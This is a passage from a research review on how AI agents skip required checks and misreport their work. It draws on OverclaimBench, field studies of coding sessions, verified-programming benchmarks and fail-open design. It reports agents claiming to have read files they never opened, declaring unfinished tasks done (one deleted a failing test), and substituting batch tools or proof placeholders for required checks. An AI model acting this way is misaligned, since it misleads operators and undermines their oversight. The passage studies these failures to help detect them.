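When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a list of steps that they had verified as safe, the pass rate rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. The number of steps therefore doesn't fully explain the failures. These models could reliably carry out a long procedure when they were given the right steps, so much of the unreliability came from having to work out the steps themselves.

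The same mistakes also tended to recur. When a model missed a permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.5% of its runs, so it would have passed all three attempts in about 14% of cases if the attempts were independent. It did so in 28%. It handled some cases reliably and others hardly at all, which limits what an operator can gain by running it again.

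### What outcome scores miss

Many benchmarks grade an agent on the final state of its environment, such as whether a database contains the right order. If the agent orders a walker without the patient's consent, the database looks the same as if the patient had consented. A test has to examine the sequence of actions to detect the violation.

Counting procedural rules can change which agent looks best. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6% of its BABA-Bench runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When runs also had to follow the procedural rules to pass, both agents passed 52.5% of them, because 36% of Claude's successful runs broke a rule, compared with about 20% of Grok's.

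Tracking only outcomes can hide how much a change hurts reliability. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark's reasoning to the minimum, the rate at which it achieved the required outcomes fell by 8.5 percentage points, but its full pass rate fell by 27. An operator who cut reasoning to save money and tracked only outcomes would see only the smaller drop.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem in τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. They re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the model and the setting, contained a violation. When a task counted as passed only if the model succeeded without a violation on all four attempts, no model passed more than 24%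 of tasks.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 28% from BABA-Bench. Cao and colleagues also counted failures such as misstating a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered. Their judge was GPT-5, one of the three models tested, and an AI judge can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. BABA-Bench's software applies its rules consistently, but it leaves out 134 rules of conduct that need judgement, so its count of 254 rule-breaking runs is probably too low.

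## Silent degradation in agents' reports

Silent degradation is a loss of checking that neither the agent's report nor the system discloses. The definition includes the system because a harness can disclose a gap that the agent's report omits, for example by displaying "150 of 200 files opened" next to the report.

### Admission, omission and overclaim

When an agent has done only part of a job, its report can be an admission, an omission or an overclaim. An admission discloses the gap, an omission leaves it out without claiming that the agent did the missing work, and an overclaim reports work that the agent's transcript shows it didn't do. If an agent opened 150 of 200 files, "I did not get to the last 50" is an admission, "I reviewed the repository and found two faults" is an omission, and "I read all 200 files" is an overclaim.

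Anyone with the transcript can apply these labels without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive. A false "I read all 200 files" could be a lie, a miscount or a stock phrase, and in each case it misinforms the operator. The labels also don't measure the quality of the work. An agent that opens 199 files and writes that it read 200 has overclaimed even if it found every fault, and an agent that opens only one file and says so has made an admission even though it did much less work.

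### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents write each kind of report. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five file-review tasks with planted defects for the agent to find.

| Review | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,000 | 4 |
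| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 54,000 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,000 | 3 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 381,000 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding software, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review, so every agent had an obvious place to mention a gap.

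The files fit in the context windows of all eight proprietary models, and the largest review fills 76% of the smallest window. A harness may compact a session before the window is full, but the smaller reviews are far too small to trigger this. Smyth and colleagues can't rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models.

Software then checked each transcript and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its subagents. A search that returned a single such line was enough. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They read every unique line in 19.3% of runs.

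Claude Opus 4.8 judged the 774 incomplete runs by comparing each agent's report with the list of untouched files. It found 152 admissions, 213 omissions and 409 overclaims. Smyth and colleagues classify omissions and overclaims as misleading, and these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the judge labelled each run eight times, all eight labels matched for 91% of runs. Chance variation in its verdicts therefore has little effect on the totals, though it could still be making the same errors each time.

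Some agents reported reading far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files in the security audit, wrote "I read the full service source", and missed all four defects. In the release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and reported reading all 221, "not a sample". The only defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened.

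A report can be literally true and still omit what the agent didn't do. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which it had. But compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

The same models sometimes disclosed what they had not done. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

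Smyth and colleagues used large, nested sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, so the 67.9% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work. Five tasks is also a small sample, even if the agents repeat each one many times. The newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, weren't among the twelve models tested.

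### How much a report without a disclosed gap tells its reader

A reader who has only an agent's report needs to know how likely it is that the work was complete. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted a gap in their work in 152 of 1,140 reports and disclosed none in the other 988. If none of the complete runs disclosed a gap, only 366 of those 988 reports (37%) came from runs that touched every file.

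Before opening the report, the reader could have estimated the chance that the run was complete from the share among all runs, 32%. Finding no gap in the report raises that chance to only 37%, or less if some agents mentioned a gap even though they had touched every file.

An explicit claim to have read everything isn't much better. Only 366 runs were complete, so at most 47% of the 775 reports that made this claim came from complete runs.

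| Model | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Complete runs among reports with no disclosed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 37% |
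| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 37% |

The percentages in the last column depend on how often agents finish the job, so they don't apply to easier work. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 reviews and doesn't disclose the gap in 80 of the other 100. Of its 980 reports without a disclosed gap, 92% come from complete reviews. The operator already knew that the agent completes 90% of its reviews, so a report without a disclosed gap raises the probability that the review is complete by only two percentage points.

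Agents could make their reports much more informative by disclosing more of the gaps in their work, even without completing more of it. If the agents in OverclaimBench had disclosed 95% of their incomplete runs instead of 20%, about 90% of the reports that disclosed no gap would have come from complete runs.

### Missed defects

An undisclosed gap would matter less if agents skipped only the files that didn't matter. The planted defects show that this wasn't so.

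| Kind of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (77%) |

The rate of missed defects was 1.8 times as high among agents that overclaimed as among agents that touched every file. Skipped material probably accounts for most of the difference, since agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't.

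Smyth and colleagues note that admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find, which may help explain the high figure for admissions. The mix of tasks may affect the other rows too, so 1.8 is only a rough measure of the effect of skipping files. A reader who sees an admission knows that someone still has to check the rest. Across all the reports with no disclosed gap, agents missed 1,335 of 2,942 planted defects (45%), and the reader had no such warning.

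### Requiring subagents

Splitting the files among subagents is an obvious remedy for incomplete reading. Smyth and colleagues tested it with three Claude and three GPT models in another 1,200 runs on the same five reviews. The prompt required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 258 of 600 (43%) | 405 of 600 (68%) |
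| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 276 of 342 (81%) | 183 of 195 (94%) |
| Complete runs among reports with no disclosed gap | 258 of 534 (48%) | 405 of 588 (69%) |

With delegation, the total number of misleading reports fell by a third because far fewer runs were incomplete, so a reader who saw only the reports would have been better off. However, a larger share of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, and Smyth and colleagues correctly conclude from this that delegation improves coverage but not honesty.

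The rise from 81% to 94% may partly reflect the size of the remaining gaps. With subagents, the average run touched 97% of the files, so many gaps were probably small and easy for the lead agent to overlook. Anthropic also acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

The experiment also suggests that many agents had done less than they could. The files and models were the same in both conditions, and adding one instruction led to complete coverage in 147 more runs.

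### False reports in real use

Estimates from real coding sessions range from 0.1% to 37%, depending on what the researchers count.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions by developers who agreed to share them, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang used a language model to find "overselling", such as declaring an unfinished task done, and to mark a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, in 0.1% of Transluce's own, and in about 1% of sessions overall.

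Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 work reports from SWE-chat with the transcript before each one and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The match with the 37% calculated from OverclaimBench is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of reports that came from complete work.

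Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted only problems that a developer had objected to in the conversation. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 23% (about 3,600) involved an agent misreporting its own work. At most 18% of sessions therefore had a problem of this kind, and probably fewer, because a session can have several.

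| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Omissions and overclaims about unread files | 55% of 1,140 test runs |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of 435 work reports |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 23% of 16,118 problems |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
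| Zhang, Transluce | Severe overselling | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The main difference between the 1.8% and 37% figures is how serious a false statement had to be to count. Both figures come from SWE-chat, so different users or agents can't be the main reason for the gap. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report, including minor ones, such as an agent reporting 14 pending tasks when there were 10. Zhang's 1.8% includes only cases that were flagrant or consequential.

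The studies also differ in how they found false statements. Tang and colleagues could find one only if the developer noticed it and complained, so they would have missed any that developers believed. Yang and colleagues checked reports whether or not anyone had objected. OverclaimBench did the same, but it used tasks designed to be demanding and looked for only one kind of gap, which software could measure exactly.

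Many false reports in real use also overstate work the agent did, rather than claim work it skipped. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing substantial work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". In 32% of the 339, the agent said that something was complete or correct throughout when an identifiable part of it wasn't. This group is the closest match to OverclaimBench's false claims of full coverage.

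When a user does catch a false claim, resolving it typically takes three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. A few cases take far longer.

It isn't clear whether misreporting is getting worse. Tang and colleagues found that it made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems per message fell. The increase in share wasn't statistically detectable in code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Misreporting is a larger share of problems in command-line tools, which became a larger part of the data over time, and this may explain some of the increase.

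### Admissions are more reliable than claims of success

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then checked 61 of the final reports against the coding agent's transcript, the finished product and the feedback the coding agent had received.

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
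| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

With only 21 admissions of failure, the true share contradicted could still be as high as about 13%. An agent that admits failure also makes fewer claims that could turn out to be false. The standard was lenient too, because a product's later failure on hidden test cases didn't count against the report unless the agent's own records already contradicted the report.

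Still, the result suggests that operators can usually believe an agent's admission of incomplete work and act on it, and that they should be careful about penalising agents for such admissions. If agents respond by leaving gaps out of their reports, operators lose the most trustworthy reports and the work is still incomplete.

The agents that the coding agents had extended showed a similar problem. Of these 33 agents, 13 reported outcomes that contradicted their own logs or stored data.

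### Why reviewers overlook gaps

Omissions in an agent's report are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of the missing item without anything on the page to question.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference with answer keys for a vocabulary task, each listing the words that fit a definition. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two correct words from others, and asked models to repair them. Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

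A larger model in the same family, with 72 billion parameters, restored 38% of the missing words. But it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct, compared with about one for the smaller models. Much of its apparent improvement came from proposing more words.

Part of the difficulty is specific to vocabulary, because a reviewer has to recall words that might fit. Chen and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.1 an easier version with a mechanical rule (such as "contains a double letter") and showed it all 15 candidate words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that needed none. After subtracting false alarms, its advantage was 30 percentage points for added words and nine for missing ones, and the nine could easily have been chance.

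Even a reviewer who can judge any named item perfectly can't be sure that a list is complete without checking everything that might belong on it or having an independent record of what should be there. For example, a count of the required files would show whether any are missing, and a full list would show which ones.

Having the full list doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the missing lines when given a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best of 14 models scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. No model scored above 40% on code changes.

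When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a model reviewer may have trouble finding the two files an agent skipped out of 200.

These models date from the first half of 2025, and today's would probably score much higher. A simple program that compares two files would get every answer right. The more lasting result is that scores rose by 36% on average when Fu and colleagues put a visible marker wherever a line was missing. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is absent, and that a marker gives it something. Similarly, a report with one row per required file, including rows marked "not read", would give a reviewer something to notice for each file the agent skipped.

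Both experiments tested models rather than people. Human reviewers may be better or worse at noticing gaps, but they too can ask about a missing item only if they think of it or have a list.

### Why agents misreport their work

Ambiguous requests probably explain some of the omissions. Someone who asks for a one-page brief on a service's main security risks may or may not expect the agent to read every file. An agent that searches for likely faults could reasonably consider the job done, in which case it has no gap to disclose. But two-thirds of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench were overclaims, such as saying that the agent had read all 240 proofs in full when it had not. That statement is false however the agent understood the request.

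Agents may also lose track of what they have done. Listing, searching and compiling files put file names into the context, and an agent could later mistake those files for ones it had read. Some AgentSWE cases fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements from a later version of its work, but the version selected for delivery was an earlier one with a higher score.

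This explanation fits OverclaimBench less well. The entire security audit is about 17,000 tokens, so Claude Fable 5 had plenty of room to remember that it had opened only 41 files. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If miscounting were the main cause, these claims should be most common when only a few files are missing. All nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE overstated the agents' success, whereas miscounting should sometimes lead agents to report less than they did.

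Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation and not an established mechanism, that a model may write the report it would expect after such a task without checking what it did.

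Training could bias agents towards reporting success. Developers train agents partly by having people or models grade their attempts. If the grader sees only the final report, or doesn't check it against the transcript, an agent that claims full coverage may score higher than one that did the same work and admits a gap. Training would then discourage agents from admitting gaps. The longer the task, the more work an agent can avoid by claiming to have done it.

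The same habit could develop even with accurate graders. If the training tasks are so short that the agent always finishes them, an agent that always reports its work as finished gets the same scores as one that does so only when it's true. The difference would not appear until the agent was given a task long enough that it left some of the work undone.

Some evidence supports the training explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims, OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 94% of incomplete runs by the later GPT-5.6 models still ended in a misleading report. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because recognising that a task is impossible differs from admitting that a possible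 one is unfinished.

Training seems the most likely explanation for the overclaims, since it accounts for why agents overstate their work rather than understate it, and why every model tested does so. But the evidence is indirect, because Tang and colleagues couldn't determine a cause for 48% of the misreporting they found, and Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes overclaiming. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and one with a grader that checks the report against the transcript. It would then compare how often each copy discloses gaps in its work.

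## Falling back to weaker checks

A fallback is what an agent or system does when it doesn't complete a required check. An agent that has to read 200 files may search them for suspicious words instead. A harness may accept a change without review if the reviewer model doesn't respond.

Some fallbacks keep the same assurance, as when one reviewer covers for another, but many keep less. To judge a fallback, an operator needs to know who chose it, how much assurance it keeps, and who finds out. Here are three that could occur in the 200-file review:

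| Who chooses | Fallback | Assurance that remains | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Searches the files for suspicious words | Catches only faults that contain those words | Nobody, unless the agent reports it or someone reads the transcript |
| Harness | Skips a second model's review when it times out | The first agent's own review | Anyone who reads the log |
| Operator | Requires a review only of files that changed this month | Full review of those files, none of the rest | The team, if the operator writes the policy down |

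A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when the check doesn't complete, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

### An agent that chooses a batch call

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether agents would read 50 files one at a time when they also had a tool that could check the whole batch in one call. In the paper's opening example, an AI promises to read each file individually and then makes a single batch call.

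With the default wording, none of the six models read files individually in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool each time. Shin then varied the wording and, for three of the models, removed the batch tool. The table shows the average share of files that each model read individually after each change.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | Batch tool removed |
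|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | – |

Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, though no model was near that average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file, so a lack of capacity can't explain why they used the batch tool before. Llama read only about a quarter of the files. Shin suggests that it may have a built-in preference for delegating, but it had nothing left to delegate to, so it seems at least as likely that Llama gave up early or lost track.

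The 0% figure depends heavily on the prompt. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", which is much less explicit than a ban on batch reading. In at least 90% of the default sessions, the models' output included a promise to follow the procedure, so the instruction must have reached them in some form. But when the prompt explicitly ruled out the batch tool, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. In another experiment, a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions.

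The models used the batch tool about as often when it gave false results as when it gave accurate ones, so they didn't seem to choose it for its reliability. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent picks a substitute check because it keeps most of the assurance of the original.

Compliance also varied widely between tasks. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when the user asked, but masked personal information before analysing a document only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so the models were simply skipping a step. Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards detailed, helpful-looking text, which a list of reasons provides and a masking step doesn't. This is plausible, but Shin didn't test it by training models under different rewards.

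In a small pilot, Shin also fine-tuned two small models on examples of good behaviour. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure, so an agent can stop choosing the weaker check and still be unable to finish the stronger one.

More recent work has found similar substitutions. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of how well coding agents followed instructions. At least ten of the reviews describe verification failures, including running narrower tests than the user had asked for and claiming that all checks had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing.

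How common such fallbacks appear depends on how strictly a study defines compliance. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts an agent as following a procedure if it calls at least half the expected tools, so an agent could skip nearly half its checks and still pass. For telecom support tasks, *PolicyGuide* (2026) requires the right outcome and every applicable step in the right order. A standard agent met these requirements in 17.5% of 160 runs, and an agent guided through the whole workflow met them in 56.2%.

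### Is the gap inevitable and undetectable?

Shin offers mathematical proofs that a common kind of training makes this gap between promises and actions inevitable, and that no reader can detect the gap from text alone. Both proofs contain a useful point, but neither supports so strong a conclusion.

The inevitability proof concerns training that rewards only what a model writes, when the user cares about what it does. Such a reward, like a grader that sees only the final report, gives an honest agent no advantage over one that falsely claims to have read every file. The proof concludes that training favours the dishonest agent only by assuming, in its last step, that agents will prefer shortcuts.

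The proof also assumes that, for a given text, behaviour varies under every policy that earns the highest reward. This comes close to assuming that no such policy always does what it promises. In practice, developers also train agents on the results of their actions, such as whether a program passes its tests. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover rewards based on tool logs. Most models also nearly always kept the audit trail, so a large gap isn't inevitable on every task.

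For the second claim, Shin divides an agent's behaviour into a part that can be predicted from its text and a remainder, and defines the gap as the remainder. The proof also assumes the remainder is statistically independent of the text. The conclusion that text can't reveal the gap then follows almost by definition.

The experiments instead measure how often agents promise to comply minus how often they do. A report's text can provide evidence of whether an agent complied. Suppose 90% of agents that read every file include specific findings from each one, compared with 20% of agents that use the batch tool. If half of all agents read every file and the other half use the batch tool, a report with such findings has an 82% chance of coming from an agent that read every file. The proof correctly shows that if two agents write identical reports, nobody can tell them apart without other evidence.

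Shin also asked nine non-experts to judge whether the agent had complied in 29 sessions, using only the text. They agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Six AI models averaged 40–53% accuracy on the same sessions, and the best result was 60%. Shin compares this with 33% for random guessing between three labels, but labelling every session compliant would have scored 52%. These readers did badly with these reports, but the test is too small to show that no reader could do better.

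*The Compliance Gap* has a single author, and its six main models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. Its practical advice doesn't depend on its theorems. An operator who cares how an agent did a task should check the tool log, which records a batch call regardless of what the agent promised.

### Proofs with missing parts

A machine-checked proof should be much harder to replace with a weaker check. In verified programming, a specification defines exactly what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program does it, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

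However, proof languages usually let an author assume a statement without proving it. People need this to draft long proofs, or to state facts about hardware and outside software that the checker can't establish. If an agent leaves an unproved statement like this in a finished proof, the checker may report success even though part of the proof is missing. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, which can report zero errors for a proof that assumes its conclusion.

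A placeholder is easier to detect than a false claim to have read a file, because it remains in the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) relied on this when testing whether models could write verified programs from 10,868 specifications. Each task contained placeholders for the model to replace with a program and its proof. Software searched every answer for known ways around the checker before counting it as a success. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming.

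Strelbytska and colleagues put similar checks outside the agent's control. Software confirms that the agent hasn't changed the problem and rejects any assumption that wasn't in the original task. A second model reviews the proof. Only a separate gatekeeper account can add the proof to the main version, and only after both the software and the reviewer accept it.

The agent can also report that a statement is false and so has no proof. This gives it an honest way to stop, but it could use the option to avoid a hard problem, so the reviewer has to work through the supposed counterexample itself. In one run the reviewer rejected the agent's claim, and the agent went on to prove the statement. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system still can't reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one that is too hard to prove.

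Stronger models need fewer placeholders because they can finish more proofs. Claude Opus 5 solved all 40 tasks in one set, while gpt-oss-120b solved none.

### Complete proofs of weak claims

A complete proof can provide little assurance if the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification and has a valid proof, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

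Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. In those cases, the models had solved the problem they were given, but it wasn't quite the one the benchmark's authors had intended.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a much larger difference between passing the checker and proving something useful. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On one set of simple programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Of the accepted samples:

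- 94.7% made no formal claim about the result the program should produce;
- 3.4% made such a claim but didn't connect it to a separate specification;
- 1.9% connected the claim to a specification.

These figures don't mean that 98% of the programs were wrong. The checker still established other properties, such as that the programs would eventually stop, and a claim can be useful without a link to a separate specification. The model was following the example in the original system's prompt, which made no formal claim about the result, and wasn't hiding unfinished work. In this case the system's designers had chosen the weaker check, and a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" could easily misunderstand that figure.

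Vempaty and colleagues wrote a simple audit that checks for the missing link in under ten milliseconds per component, and they required every program from their own system to pass it. Even then, 11.5% of the verified samples on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, though the tests can't establish the cause of each one. The audit confirms only that a proof refers to a specification, so someone still has to check that the specification describes the right behavior.

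### A content filter that doesn't run

Sometimes the system triggers the fallback without involving the agent. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service uses models to screen prompts and answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026.

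The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, but it also contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, which lets the application fail closed by withholding the answer. If the application checks only the status code, it will treat the answer as normal, and the user will have no sign that anything went wrong.

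The April 2026 documentation page calls the field that contains this error "content_filter_results", while Microsoft's November 2025 version called it "content_filter_result". Software that looks for the wrong name could miss the error.

When the filter fails, the model may still refuse a harmful request, and Microsoft separately monitors for abuse. But neither replaces a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

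Operators can also choose a weaker filter. Microsoft lets approved customers turn the filter off, or have it label harmful content without blocking it. A crisis support service might have a good reason to do this, since its users need to discuss self-harm. The customer knows about the change in this case, but its users may not.

### What browsers did when a security check failed

Web browsers had a similar fallback for years. A website identifies itself with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If someone steals the website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check with the authority's server whether a certificate had been revoked, but they usually accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond.

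This made the check weakest during an actual attack. An attacker who impersonates a website with a stolen key generally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually block the browser's query to the certificate authority too. The browser would then accept the revoked certificate and show the user an ordinary secure connection.

Browser makers had practical reasons to let browsers fail open. If browsers had failed closed, an outage at one authority could have cut people off from every website that used its certificates. Public Wi-Fi networks also often block everything except a login page until the user logs in, so the browser might have been unable to check that page's certificate.

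The main replacements don't need a live answer. In 2012, Chrome stopped querying authorities about most certificates and began relying on a list of important revocations that Google sends to the browser in advance. Firefox now downloads a compressed record that covers far more revocations. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate authorities, shut down its live status service in August 2025.

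Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful even if a browser never learns of the revocation. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026, is now 200 days, and will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

### Why systems fail open

A service that fails closed stops whenever any of its checks is unavailable. If it needs ten independent checks and each is available 99.9% of the time, all ten are available only about 99% of the time. The service would be down for roughly seven hours a month, compared with about 45 minutes if it needed only one check.

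Failed checks are a bigger problem in long agent runs. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that each need a check, and each check has a 99.9% chance of responding. The chance that every check responds is about 37%, so a harness that ends the run after one failure will stop most runs early. Retrying each failed check once would raise that chance to about 99.9% if the failures were brief and independent, but it wouldn't help much during a long outage.

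Operators also see the problems caused by failing closed much sooner than those caused by failing open. Users complain as soon as a service blocks their work. If the service fails open, nothing seems wrong until a harmful action gets through, which may be months later, and the harm may fall on someone other than the operator. An operator who judges by complaints alone will probably conclude that failing open is harmless.

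### When failing open is right

Failing open is sometimes the better choice. As a rough guide, it costs less on average when

q × s × H < D,

where q is the chance that the action is harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the check would catch, H is the cost of the harm, and D is the cost of blocking the action.

Suppose an agent answers customer emails, one reply in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of harm, and the check would catch 90% of those replies. Checking a reply then prevents an average of nine cents of harm. If blocking the reply costs $2 in staff time, the operator should let it through. If each harmful reply would instead cause $50,000 of harm, the check would prevent an average of $4.50, and the operator should block the reply.

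The operator should use the chance of harm given that the check has failed, which may be much higher than usual. With certificates, an attack could cause the failure. Even without an attacker, a long and complicated action may be more likely both to time out the reviewer and to contain a mistake. If harmful replies were 100 times as common as usual among emails whose checks failed, the average harm prevented would rise from nine cents to $9, and the operator should block those emails.

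Blocking an action can also be dangerous. Electrically locked fire exits should unlock when the power fails, because people may need to get out. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. Clearing an inbox is different, because waiting another day would do the owner little harm and a deleted email may be gone for good. If the owner doesn't answer a request for approval, the agent should leave the email alone.

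## Cutting, splitting or moving the checks

When an agent keeps leaving checks unfinished, its operator can change the protocol instead of deciding each time whether to fail open or closed. The operator can cut some checks, split the procedure into parts, or move checks to a later review or another agent.

### The argument for a lighter protocol

The case for cutting has two premises and a conclusion:

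1. A check that nobody carries out gives no assurance.
2. Past some load, adding checks makes an agent less likely to carry out the others.
3. A shorter protocol can therefore give more assurance than a longer one.

If anything, the first premise understates the problem. An operator who wrongly believes that the agent did a check is worse off than one who never asked for it, because the operator won't have anyone else do it.

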